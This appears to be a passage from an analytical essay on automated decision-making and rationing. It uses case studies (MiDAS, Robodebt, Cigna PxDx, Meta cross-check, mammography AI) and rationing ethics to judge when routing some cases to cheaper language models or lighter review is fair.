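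In another case, a delivery driver in Israel applied for a five-day trip that his employer was paying for. Officials refused him for lack of evidence, although they had already confirmed his details with the company. By the time they reversed the decision, the travel dates had passed and the employer no longer wanted to pay for a trip. Officials then refused him again for that reason, leaving a refusal on his record that could count against him in future applications.

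The Swedish trial could have overlooked missed cancers just as easily. It counted 82 of the 420 known cancers in the AI group only because it kept following women after screening had cleared them. If the researchers had relied on what the radiologists found, they would have recorded these women as healthy.

### Four conditions that the trial met

The Swedish score ranked mammograms by the risk of cancer, which is what the screening programme wanted to find. A useful test of what a score predicts is whether the operator could change it by treating people differently, while the people themselves stayed the same. Medical bills fail this test because a hospital can lower them by offering fewer appointments, without making the patient healthier. A country's visa refusals also fail, because the Home Office can raise them by examining applicants more closely, even if the applicants are no less honest.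 Cancer passes because a tumour is there whether or not radiologists find it.

A score that predicts the right target can still work better for some groups than others. The researchers checked this for age and breast density but didn't record race or ethnicity, so they couldn't look for the kind of gap that Obermeyer and colleagues found.

An operator needs to measure the right outcome as well as follow up every case. The American insurers had complete records of what patients cost, and by that measure the score looked fair. The evidence that it was unfair was in the same patients' diagnoses and blood tests, which the hospital also had. In Sweden, the follow-up measured the harm that lighter reading was most likely to cause, and it didn't depend on women complaining about their screening.

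The trial also tested the cutoff between one radiologist and two. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. This was reassuring evidence that the cutoff did not lead radiologists to find fewer cancers, and the count of interval cancers was a stricter test of that. By contrast, a cutoff at the 97th percentile fixes how many patients a hospital selects but does not show how ill someone has to be to benefit. The visa tool's boundaries were fragile. Staff in Croydon told Bolt that temporarily deleting a single question had turned some green applications amber.

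A tested cutoff is only known to work under the conditions of the test. MASAI used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. A clinic with less experienced radiologists might need to send more mammograms to two readers. Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, also provides some support for lighter reading. Replacing one of two radiologists with AI in that trial did not reduce the number of cancers found by more than the trial's limit, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

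Finally, in Sweden a radiologist still read each low-scoring mammogram and could call the woman back for more tests, whatever the software had predicted. The American programme similarly prompted doctors to consider enrolling patients who scored above the 55th percentile, but not those below it. A patient who rarely saw a doctor could fall below that line because their bills were low, and would also have had fewer appointments at which a doctor might notice the mistake.

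## What happened to people whose cases got quick automated handling?

Some organizations have gone further than the Swedish trial by removing human reviewers or leaving them about a second per case. Michigan's unemployment agency let software accuse claimants of fraud, Australia's welfare department let software calculate debts, and the American health insurer Cigna let its doctors reject claims without opening the patient's file.

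All three systems date from before language models were common in this kind of work. They are evidence of what institutions do when they make decisions cheaper, but not of how often a model like Luna or Sol would make the same mistakes.

### Fraud findings without an investigator

Michigan was short of money when it built its automated system. Unemployment peaked at 15.3% after the 2008 financial crisis, and by 2010 the state's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). The state's auditor had also found that the agency may have missed millions of dollars in overpayments.

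The agency spent about $44 million on new software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. Charette reports in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* that one aim was to cut more than 400 jobs, about a third of the staff. The software also brought in revenue, because the number of people suspected of fraud rose fivefold and the penalty was four times the amount in question. Someone accused of taking $1,000 could owe $5,000 in total. In little more than a year, the agency's funds grew from around $3 million to more than $69 million.

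No investigator asked whether the claimant had meant to deceive anyone. When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. A federal appeals court explained in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* that failing to return it or choosing certain multiple-choice answers led to a finding of fraud. The four people in that case had already stopped receiving benefits when the agency flagged them.

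Many of the discrepancies were not real. An earlier ruling, *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, describes an "income-spreading" formula that divided a person's earnings for a quarter evenly across its 13 weeks. Suppose a worker earned $6,500 in January, lost the job, and claimed benefits in February and March. The formula would show earnings of $500 every week, as if the worker had secretly kept the job while claiming benefits.

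The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's MiDAS system began issuing fraud findings in October 2013, and the agency stopped the fully automated ones in August 2015. It later reviewed the cases that nobody had appealed and published the final results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| | Decided by computer alone | Referred to an investigator |
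|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Fraud findings reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Approximate number reversed | 34,200 | 9,900 |

News reports often give the first figure as 93%. That number comes from an earlier stage of the review, when the agency had checked 22,427 of about 53,600 cases (Associated Press, January 2017).

A reversal didn't always mean the claimant was owed money. In most of these cases, the agency said, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. They might still have had to repay $1,000, but not the $4,000 penalty.

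Cases with staff involvement still had a high error rate of 44%, about half the rate for automated cases. Some of that gap may come from the kinds of cases in each group, because nobody assigned cases to investigators at random. The cases with staff involvement had also included contact with the claimant, according to an earlier notice, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). People who had moved and never saw the questionnaire were probably more likely to end up in the automated group, and also more likely to be innocent of the fraud the agency inferred from their silence. If investigators had handled all the automated cases and got 44% of them wrong, the agency would have made about 16,500 fewer false findings, but that estimate assumes the two groups of cases were alike.

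Only about 7% of the fraud cases from the period went through appeals, 4,955 by the agency's count. People who appealed usually fared well. The Hill's *Levin demands review of alleged fraud in Michigan's jobless benefits program* cites the state auditor's finding that appeals upheld only 8% of the computer's fraud findings, while 64% ended in reversal or dismissal.

Carr describes people who, beyond the penalties, lost part of their wages, their tax refunds, their cars or their homes, and some who went bankrupt. The agency said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. A separate $20 million settlement covered about 3,000 people, or roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees. It won final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). By Carr's count, about 40,000 people had been falsely accused.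 The settlement covered so few of them partly because a 2019 Michigan Supreme Court ruling admitted only people from whom the state first took money on or after March 9, 2015, according to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022).

### Robodebt and the cases that nobody used to review

Before they automated their checks for overpayment, Australian welfare officials compared the income that people on benefits had declared with what employers had reported to the tax office. They then picked the roughly 20,000 files a year with the largest gaps and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read each file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer for details. The final report of the government's Royal Commission, a public inquiry, describes this process, and the report's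 overview appears in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

In 2015, the government decided to pursue 866,857 discrepancies from three past financial years. Officers would have reviewed about 60,000 files from those years under the old method, so most of the new targets were people whose cases had ranked too low for an officer to review. The government would previously have left these people alone, but under the new system, which became known as Robodebt, it sent them automated demands for an explanation.

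The government expected gross savings of A$1.1 billion from these reviews. The savings depended on keeping officials out of the process, so the letters left out the compliance team's phone number and sent people to a website. Recipients now had to explain the gap, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months.

If the person didn't reply, or only confirmed the employer's total, the software spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year. Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. The year's income is A$13,000, which averages A$500 for each of the 26 fortnights. Suppose benefits shrink by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$300 a fortnight. The student then appears to have received A$100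 too much in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. With the 10% penalty that the scheme usually added, the debt comes to A$1,430, although the student declared everything correctly and owes nothing.

Averaging income gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Its mistakes affect people with casual or seasonal work, who are also the most likely to move on and off benefits.

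The department had early evidence that most people would not correct the figures, because only about 40% made contact in the 2015 pilots. The commission concluded that, at full scale, 60% of the planned reviews could be expected to produce debts that were probably inaccurate, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. The department went ahead without a proper evaluation. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 notices a week, equal to the number of files its officers used to review in a year. By late January 2017, 76% of people who had gone through the online system had debts based on averaging.

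No one has published an error rate for Australia's Robodebt scheme like Michigan's. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest settlement, Beach (2026) found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or around A$4,100 each. The government collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them before the scheme ended in November 2019, and later promised refunds.

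A person with an unlawful debt could still owe part of it. The settlement has a category for people whose debts, when officials recalculated them without averaging, were at least as large as the amount the government had taken. Others paid money they never owed because they couldn't find old payslips or couldn't face the process.

The government now has to pay A$475 million in compensation, on top of about A$112 million from a first settlement in 2021. The new settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death. Beach wrote that many deaths connected to these debts had been documented.

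The Royal Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with social security law, but the proposal that went to cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing that proposal, and that in 2017 another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. It cleared four other people of corruption. It did not refer anyone for prosecution because key admissions could not be used as evidence in a criminal trial.

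The scheme didn't achieve its planned savings either. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to answer questions. The department had also overestimated the number and size of the debts.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure to diagnosis", compares the test or treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis and picks out combinations that Cigna doesn't consider medically justified. It handles fairly routine claims, such as those for vitamin D blood tests. A company doctor then signs off on the denials, which keeps a doctor in the process at least formally.

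According to ProPublica, which obtained internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours of work, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each claim.

Hilton reports in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* that Cigna has said only a small subset of services goes through PxDx. In its formal reply to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke the law.

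The time per claim is strong evidence that doctors did not consider each patient's circumstances, but we can't infer from it how many denials were wrong. A doctor who read the whole file might still deny a test that the policy never covers for the patient's diagnosis, but a doctor who never opens the file will miss any second diagnosis that justifies the test.

Appeals can't settle the question because so few people file them. PBS cites federal data showing that American health insurers denied more than 49 million claims in 2021 and that customers appealed only about 0.2% of those denials. At that rate, Cigna would have received appeals for about 600 of the 300,000 denials. A patient with a small bill has little reason to spend an afternoon on an appeal, even one that is likely to succeed.

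The courts haven't settled it either. Patients sued Cigna in July 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case proceed. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that claims about Cigna's duties to its members and unfair competition survived, given the company's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care. Those claims concern Cigna's review process. According to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025), the judge dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits because none of the six plaintiffs had alleged enough facts to support them, though they could try again.

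Two named plaintiffs remain after a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) dated August 12 removed the third. Both sides asked for more time in another *Joint Stipulation* (2026) later that month. They were still collecting evidence, and the court had not yet decided whether the two plaintiffs could represent other patients.

### The accounts that Meta checks twice

Meta's cross-check programme added review for people the company didn't want to offend, rather than reducing it for low-priority cases. When software or a moderator flagged a post by certain politicians, celebrities, business partners and other prominent users, Meta left it up until further reviewers had looked at it. Most people's flagged posts came down straight away.

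Meta didn't give everyone a second look because of the cost. It was making about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its rules on Facebook and Instagram. Even if 99% were correct, it would make a million mistakes a day.

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up and funds to review its moderation decisions, published its findings on cross-check in December 2022. It concluded that the programme, which Meta had presented as a way to avoid mistakes, seemed designed more to serve business interests. Decisions took more than five days on average, and a post that broke the rules could keep spreading during that time. The board also found that Meta had not tracked whether cross-check made its decisions more accurate, so its error rate can't be compared with the one for ordinary users.

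Extra review helped the person who posted, but it could hurt the people the post was about. Someone harassed by a famous account had to wait days for a decision that would have been immediate if the harasser had been unknown. Ordinary users could therefore be harmed both when Meta wrongly removed their posts and when it was slow to remove posts harassing them.

By the time of the board's report, Meta had added a second route into the programme. It scored posts from all users to pick some for extra review, using factors such as the sensitivity of the topic and the likelihood that the first decision was wrong. This route selected posts more by what was at stake than by who had posted them, though Meta kept its list of favoured accounts. In March 2023, Meta agreed to adopt 26 of the board's 32 recommendations fully or in part. It declined to publicly label the accounts on the list.

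In January 2025, Meta announced that it had begun using language models to give a second opinion on some posts before taking action. Because a model's review costs less than a human's, it could in principle reach many more ordinary users. How many mistakes it corrects depends on how often the model disagrees with first decisions that are wrong.

### Appointments without a doctor in the room

Language models have also begun to replace part of a doctor's appointment. Akido Labs runs clinics in Southern California where a medical assistant meets the patient and asks questions generated by the company's software, ScopeAI. The software suggests diagnoses and treatments, and a doctor approves or changes them afterwards. In a September 2025 MIT Technology Review article, Akido said the system let doctors see four to five times as many patients.

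Many of these patients are on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. This is partly because Medicaid's payment rules allowed the doctor to approve the software's suggestions without speaking to the patient, while many other insurers' rules did not. Two people with the same symptoms could therefore get different amounts of a doctor's attention depending on their insurance, much as two people with the same question get Sol or Luna depending on their ChatGPT plan.

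Akido required the correct diagnosis to be among the software's top three suggestions at least 92% of the time in tests on past cases. The correct diagnosis could therefore be missing in up to 8% of cases, though the doctor would catch some of these. At the time, the company had not compared patients' health after these appointments with their health after ordinary ones, so despite evidence of unequal assignment, there was no evidence on whether patients did worse.

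Akido's defence is that there aren't enough doctors and that these patients would otherwise wait months or go without care. This is a serious argument, since waiting half a year for an appointment can itself harm a diabetic. The trials at Penda's clinics in Kenya modestly support it, because advice from a language model improved the records there without any clear harm. But Penda added software to appointments that patients were already having with a trained clinician, while Akido took the doctor out of the room, so Akido's approach needs its own test. The defence also gets weaker if a clinic starts using the software for patients who could have seen a doctor promptly.

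### Language models in asylum and benefit cases

Britain's Home Office has tested a language model on asylum claims, where a mistake can send someone back to danger. The model summarised interview transcripts to reduce officials' reading time. In an evaluation published in 2025, the Home Office estimated that the summaries saved 23 minutes per case. The department removed 9% of the summaries from the pilot because they were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript.

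Officials still made the decisions, so a bad summary didn't automatically lead to a bad decision. The risk is that a summary leaves out something important. If someone mentions an arrest once in a long interview and the summary omits it, an official who doesn't read the transcript has no reason to look for it. Time savings don't measure how often this changes a result. The Home Office could measure it by having one official decide each case from the summary and another decide it from the full transcript.

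In 2024, Nevada hired Google to build a system that would read transcripts of unemployment appeals and draft a ruling for a human referee to check. The state had a large backlog, and late rulings are hard on people without a wage. But Michigan's errors came to light in appeals, and a referee who has a few minutes to check a fluent draft may catch fewer errors than one who has to write the ruling.

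### Was the cheap processing to blame?

More careful processing would not have prevented some of these failures, because the rule being applied was legally wrong. Robodebt is the clearest example. The law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight, but the scheme used averaged income. An Australian official who spent a whole afternoon on the student's case but still averaged the income would have arrived at the same false debt of A$1,430.

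By May 2017, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had reviewed 14,454 of the fraud cases that had some staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of them (48%). In 72% of those reversals, the original finding had relied on wages averaged over a quarter, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Without those cases, about 9,500 remain, of which the agency reversed about 1,900, or 20%. Using averaged wages therefore seems to account for more than half of the error rate in cases that a person had handled. This estimate is rough because the agency reversed these findings by default unless the employer supplied weekly wages, so some of the claimants may really have been working.

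But both governments averaged earnings because it cost less. Finding out what somebody earned in a particular week means contacting an employer, who may not reply, and Michigan's agency complained about this during its review. Quarterly and annual totals were already in the computer. The hospital score that predicted bills instead of illness had a similar origin, since the insurer already had the bills. So "wrong data" and "cheap processing" are only partly rival explanations, because the operators used the wrong data to avoid needing people to collect the right data.

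Weak appeal rights are a good explanation of why the errors lasted, but a less convincing one of why they happened. Michigan's appeal rights were generous on paper. A claimant could ask the agency to reconsider, go to an administrative judge, request a rehearing, then turn to a commission and finally to the state courts. The federal appeals court pointed to these steps in 2023 when it ruled that two supervisors could not be held personally liable to the four remaining plaintiffs. But about 93% of the fraud cases never went through an appeal. In Australia, tribunal members repeatedly threw out debts based on averaging. The department corrected those cases but kept using averaging in everyone else's, which was easier because the tribunal didn't publish those decisions.

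Automation also removed a limit on the damage. Robodebt made unlawful demands of 433,000 people in about four years. A department that reviews 20,000 files a year would need more than 21 years to do the same, even if it got every case wrong. Slow, expensive processing allows more time for complaints and court cases to stop a bad rule before it affects so many people, although being slow doesn't make it more accurate.

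Michigan collected penalties on false fraud findings, Australia collected repayments on false debts, and a wrongly denied claim saves money for whoever funds the health plan. All three operators therefore had less reason to look for their mistakes, even apart from the cost of careful review. OpenAI earns nothing extra when Luna gives a wrong answer about ibuprofen and lithium, so these cases are a poor guide to what happens on a free chatbot. They are a better guide to what could happen if an insurer or a welfare office used a language model for the same job.

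Of these examples, PxDx has the least evidence about results, though it should be the best test of whether low-cost handling alone causes harm, because Cigna's doctors could have opened the files and didn't. An independent doctor could review a random sample of the denied claims with the full records and count how many Cigna should have paid. Until then, Michigan has the only measured difference between quick and slower handling, and part of that difference probably comes from which cases the investigators got.

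## When is it fair to give some cases less careful processing?

Michigan's false fraud findings don't show that every case needs an investigator. In the Swedish trial, one radiologist read most of the mammograms instead of two, and screening still found more cancers. Reading every image twice would have used time that radiologists could spend on other patients. This kind of defence of lighter processing has three premises and a conclusion:

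1. There isn't enough careful processing for every case.
2. Careful processing does more good in some cases than in others, and the operator can tell which.
3. Using it where it does little leaves less for cases where it would do more.
4. Therefore, some cases should get less of it.

Each premise is true of some operators and false of others. Even where all three hold, who should get less still depends on what counts as a fair division.

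### Real shortages and chosen ones

Much of the philosophy of rationing comes from medicine. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) discuss things like donor hearts and flu vaccines in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*. They point out that a heart, unlike money, has no substitute and no use outside medicine, and that denying it to one patient makes it available to another.

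Calls to a strong model are scarce in the way donor hearts are only when the operator's chips are all in use and one user's long request makes another user wait. At other times, the limit is a budget that someone chose.

The hospital's medication helpline would struggle to justify rationing Sol on the grounds that it is scarce. At list prices, quick answers to the helpline's 10,000 monthly questions would cost about $60 from Sol and $3 from Luna. Adding reasoning would raise Sol's bill to about $460. Human review at $1.50 per question would cost $15,000, and a pharmacist would probably cost more, so the hospital may well have to ration its pharmacists.

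A shortage can be hard to avoid even when it results from a choice. A company with a billion users could give all of them the strong model if it raised prices, sold advertising or accepted lower profits, but it may close its free plan if the plan loses too much money. A welfare office can't increase its own budget, though the legislature can, so officials may divide their few reviews fairly while the legislature is at fault for funding so few. Persad and colleagues similarly thought it premature to apply their own rationing system to health care as a whole before reducing waste and increasing spending.

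Shortages of computing capacity may also pass within hours. Persad and colleagues reject treating the sickest patients first when organs are permanently scarce, because a patient passed over today may be worse off later, with no organ left. They concede that the rule makes more sense in a temporary shortage. An operator whose chips are all in use at 6 p.m. could answer urgent questions immediately and let everyone else choose between waiting for the strong model and getting the cheap model's answer now.

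The third premise fails when the time or money saved isn't spent on other cases. British visa officials did spend less time on green applications and more on red ones. But Michigan's agency had planned to cut about a third of its staff, so it was not going to use the time its software saved to review other claims more carefully.

### A hundred strong-model calls

Suppose an operator has 1,000 cases but really can make only 100 calls to the strong model. Group A has 900 of the cases, and using the strong model instead of the cheap one reduces its error rate from 10% to 2%. Group B has the other 100, and the strong model reduces its error rate only from 20% to 16%.

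| Policy | Calls to A and B | Errors in A | Errors in B | Total errors | Total if errors in B count three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No strong model | 0 and 0 | 90 | 20 | 110 | 150 |
| All calls to A | 100 and 0 | 82 | 20 | 102 | 142 |
| All calls to B | 0 and 100 | 90 | 16 | 106 | 138 |
| Equal lottery (average result) | 90 and 10 | 82.8 | 19.6 | 102.4 | 141.6 |
| At most 18% errors in B | 50 and 50 | 86 | 18 | 104 | 140 |

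Each call prevents an average of 0.08 errors in group A and 0.04 in group B, so the operator gets the fewest errors by giving every call to group A. Group B gets none, even though its error rate was already twice as high.

A router that escalated the hardest cases would instead send all 100 strong-model calls to group B, where the cheap model fails most often, and prevent four errors. Picking cases at random would prevent 7.6 on average. To do better than random selection, the operator has to know where the strong model helps most.

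The second premise assumes that the operator knows how much the strong model helps each group, but this is hard to measure in a small group. If the operator tested each model on a separate sample of 100 cases from group B, the estimated gain of 4 percentage points would have a margin of error of more than 10 points either way. The true gain could easily be larger than the 8 points in group A. Sending some randomly chosen group B cases to the strong model would cost little and produce evidence about how much it helps there.

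The last column of the table assumes that a mistake in B does three times as much harm as one in A, perhaps because B's questions are about medicines and A's are about appointments. A call to B then prevents 0.12 units of harm and a call to A prevents 0.08, so the operator prevents the most harm by giving everything to B. A call would prevent the same amount of harm in either group if a mistake in B did twice as much harm as one in A.

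No test of the models can supply that number. Persad and colleagues likewise say that judging "medical need" takes values as well as clinical facts. Doctors can estimate how long a patient will live with a new liver, but deciding how much those years should count against another patient's is a value judgement.

### Rationing principles from medicine

Persad and colleagues compare eight simple principles, which they group by the value behind each. The table's last column gives a rough counterpart to each principle for strong-model calls.

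| Value | Principle | Their verdict for scarce life-saving treatment | Who would get the strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Lottery | Include | Cases picked at random |
| Equal treatment | First come, first served | Exclude | Whoever asks before the budget runs out |
| Priority to the worst off | Sickest first | Exclude | Whoever is in the most danger now |
| Priority to the worst off | Youngest first | Include | Whoever has had the least help so far |
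| Greatest total benefit | Most lives saved | Include | Cases where it prevents the most serious errors |
| Greatest total benefit | Most years of life saved | Include | Cases where it prevents the most harm |
| Social usefulness | Usefulness to others | Only in some public health emergencies | Nurses who will advise many patients |
| Social usefulness | Reward for past sacrifice | Only for irreplaceable people who suffered serious losses | People who gave something up for the service |

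"Principles for Allocation of Scarce Medical Interventions" distinguishes insufficient principles from flawed ones. A lottery is insufficient because it ignores things that matter, such as how much a patient would benefit, but it can still be part of a fair system. First come, first served is flawed because it lets things that shouldn't matter, such as wealth, affect who gets treated. Well-off people hear about a treatment sooner, travel faster, and can queue without worrying about work or childcare.

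By the same test, a router that picks a model by message length is flawed. In Koul's experiment, people learning English got weaker models slightly more often because they left out small words, which has nothing to do with how much help they need.

Persad and colleagues recommend a system that combines all the principles they would include except rewards for past sacrifice, and gives people aged about 15 to 40 the best chance of treatment. *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources* notes that other ethicists dispute many of Persad and colleagues' positions. The four underlying values have had more lasting support. According to *Ethical triage during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Emanuel and other colleagues proposed a very similar list in 2020 for rationing care during the pandemic.

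*Ethics of allocation of donor organs* argues that the real dispute over who gets an organ is between helping the worst off and producing the greatest total benefit. It treats equality as a rule against using irrelevant facts such as ethnicity or socioeconomic status. The operator with 100 calls faces much the same choice between B, where errors are more common, and A, where each call prevents more errors.

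### Helping the group with the most errors

Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, starts from an example by the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A parent has two children, one healthy and one with a painful disability. The family can move to a city, where the disabled child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. The healthy child would gain more from the suburb than the disabled child would from the city, but Nagel still thinks it is more urgent to help the disabled child. Parfit uses the name Priority View for the general idea that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who gets it.

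Utilitarians also often help badly off people first, because a small improvement can make a big difference to them. This reason doesn't apply to group B, where the strong model helps less. If every error does equal harm, only someone who accepts a smaller total benefit to help the worse off would give B all the calls.

Parfit leaves it to our judgement how much more a benefit to the worse off should count. In this example, it would have to count more than twice as much. Two weaker reasons can together meet that threshold. If an error in B does 1.5 times as much harm, and B's position makes preventing that harm 1.5 times as important, then preventing an error in B counts 2.25 times as much.

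But group B may not be worse off in the sense that matters, since getting worse answers from the cheap model doesn't mean having a worse life. Its members could be surgeons with difficult clinical questions, while group A includes people who can't afford a doctor. Parfit distinguishes being worse off over a whole life, being worse off now, and having an urgent need. An operator usually knows most about urgent needs, because people mention them in their messages, and least about whole lives.

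Another option is to make sure everyone has enough, as Harry Frankfurt proposed in *Equality as a Moral Ideal*. According to *Is Harry Frankfurt’s ‘Doctrine of Sufficiency’ Sufficient?* (2016), Frankfurt thought that what matters morally is whether each person has enough to be reasonably content, given their aims and circumstances, not how their share compares with others'. The article argues that his original arguments for this view have critical problems.

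An operator could apply the idea by setting a segment floor of 82% correct answers for group B. B would need 50 calls and A would get the rest, and the two groups would have 104 errors in total. Each percentage point added to the floor would move another 25 calls from A to B, preventing one error in B and allowing two more in A.

It is hard to say what counts as "enough". If the limit is 15%, even all 100 calls would not bring B's error rate down to it. Someone who cared only about reaching the limit would see no point in giving B any calls, even though the calls would prevent four errors there. The Priority View doesn't have this problem, because every improvement for the worse off counts. An error rate of 18% also affects members of the group differently, since 82 have a correct answer and 18 have a wrong one.

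Many people seem to want a mixture of principles. Cookson and Dolan's *Principles of justice in health care rationing* discusses a study in which small groups decided how to set priorities among four patients. The participants seemed to combine need, total benefit and equality. One way to combine such principles is to limit errors in B and send the remaining calls wherever they prevent the most errors.

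### What does the operator owe each person?

In the philosopher John Broome's theory, fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, so people with equal claims should get the same. A person has a claim to something when others owe it to them, and it isn't enough that they would benefit from it.

If all 1,000 cases have an equal claim to one of the 100 calls, the operator can't use the calls without treating some cases unequally. Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly* that, on this view, withholding the calls from every case would be perfectly fair. A lottery is second best, because it gives every case an equal chance but leaves 900 without the strong model. It's still fairer than giving the calls to A.

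Broome also thinks that fairness can be outweighed, however. In *Kamm on fairness* (1998), he considers a choice between saving one person and saving five. He holds that tossing a coin would be the only fair procedure, but that you should save the five anyway because the good you would do outweighs the unfairness. Much less good is at stake in the 100-call example. A lottery causes only 0.4 more errors on average than giving everything to A, so even someone who values fairness modestly could prefer the lottery.

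If claims differ in strength, the operator can weight the lottery. Suppose that each case in B has a claim three times as strong, because an error there does three times as much harm. Then

900p + 100 × 3p = 100,

which gives a chance p of about 8.3% for each case in A and 25% for each case in B. On average, 75 calls go to A and 25 to B. There are 103 errors, or 141 with errors in B counted three times.

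This depends on what people have a claim to, and Piller notes that Broome's theory leaves that open. If everyone has an equal claim to a strong-model call, an equal lottery is the natural choice. If the claim is to a correct answer, B starts with 80% of its claims satisfied and A with 90%. Even if the operator gave B every strong-model call, B would reach only 84%, still below A's 90%.

Computation is also easier to divide than a donor heart. An operator that can't give everyone the strong model may be able to give everyone a little more reasoning on the cheaper one, without needing a lottery for the strong model. Whether it should do this depends on how much the extra reasoning helps.

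Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, illustrate a weakness in Broome's view with a debtor, Romeo, who owes Abram 20 and Benvolio 60 but has only 40. Romeo could pay them 10 and 30, but if only proportions matter, paying 5 and 15 and keeping the rest is just as fair. They argue that fairness also has an absolute side, in that Romeo owes Abram the full 20 whatever happens to anyone else.

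Welfare claimants have a claim like Abram's. If the law entitles each of them to $200 a week, paying them all $100 would treat them equally but still be unfair to each. The debts Australia calculated by averaging incomes were unfair in this way, and spreading the mistakes more evenly would not have helped. Free chatbot users have a weaker claim to any particular model, since the company never promised them one. They can more plausibly claim that the company should not mislead them about what they're getting or leave them in avoidable danger.

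### Should people be able to pay for the strong model?

Selling access has advantages. People can often judge how much an answer matters to them better than a router can estimate it, and someone preparing for a court hearing can decide that a month's subscription is worth the price. Payment can also fund more calls, whereas selling a donor heart would not produce another one. Suppose the operator sells all 100 calls to group A at a price that covers two calls each, then uses the money to give B another 100. There would be 82 errors in A and 16 in B, or 98 in total. That total is lower than under any policy in the table, and none of those policies would give either group fewer errors.

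This defence works only if the money pays for better service to people who don't subscribe. A company could instead keep it as profit or spend it on training its next model. Subscribers might still help free users indirectly by keeping the company in business, but outsiders can't check how much.

Without that extra supply, payment can move calls away from the people who need them most. Suppose an error would do $100 of harm to someone in A and $300 to someone in B. A strong-model call would be worth $8 to the person in A (8% of $100) and $12 to the person in B (4% of $300). If people in B can pay only half of what a call is worth to them, they will offer $6, and A will buy every call. With each error in B counted three times, the error total is then 142, compared with 138 if the operator gave the calls to B.

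Persad and colleagues don't consider ability to pay a plausible basis for allocating scarce life-saving treatment. In *The equality of lotteries*, Saunders (2008) argues that a lottery is better than an auction when candidates have equal claims, because it keeps out unjust influences. The argument was prompted by a lottery for school places in Brighton and Hove, England.

Most chatbot requests have low stakes, and few people would object to a company charging for better poems. The objection is stronger when the stakes are high and the buyer can't judge the product. Someone who asks whether ibuprofen is safe with lithium doesn't know that this question is worth paying to have answered more carefully. The objection is close to decisive for a public body such as a welfare office, which owes claimants a correct decision whether or not they can pay for a careful one.

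Subscribers might claim priority because they fund the service. This resembles rewarding people for past sacrifices, which Persad and colleagues would limit to irreplaceable people who have suffered serious losses, such as former organ donors. A monthly subscription isn't a sacrifice of that kind. Subscribers' simpler claim is that the company sold them the stronger model and should provide it.

### Taking the strong model away from everyone

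An operator can always make its service more equal by making it worse. Suppose it has used all 100 strong-model calls on group A and then drops the strong model. The gap between the groups' error rates shrinks from 10.9 percentage points to 10, but eight more people in A get a wrong answer and nobody in B benefits.

Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must call this an improvement in at least one respect. Parfit calls this the Levelling Down Objection. The philosopher Larry Temkin, whom Parfit quotes, accepts the implication. Temkin thinks a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is, but he would not blind anybody, because equality isn't all that matters. Parfit (2012) answers that we should reject a theory that gives implausible reasons, even if its overall verdict is right.

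The Priority View avoids the problem because it is based on how badly off people are, regardless of how others are doing. Parfit compares the badly off to people high on a mountain, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody lived below them. Similarly, Group B's 20% error rate is a reason to help B, and raising Group A's error rate would not help B.

The levelling-down objection is a good answer to anyone who wants to abolish premium models purely for equality, but a company can't use it to dismiss a policy that moves calls from one group to another. Giving B 50 of A's calls is a trade-off, because it causes four more errors in A but prevents two in B.

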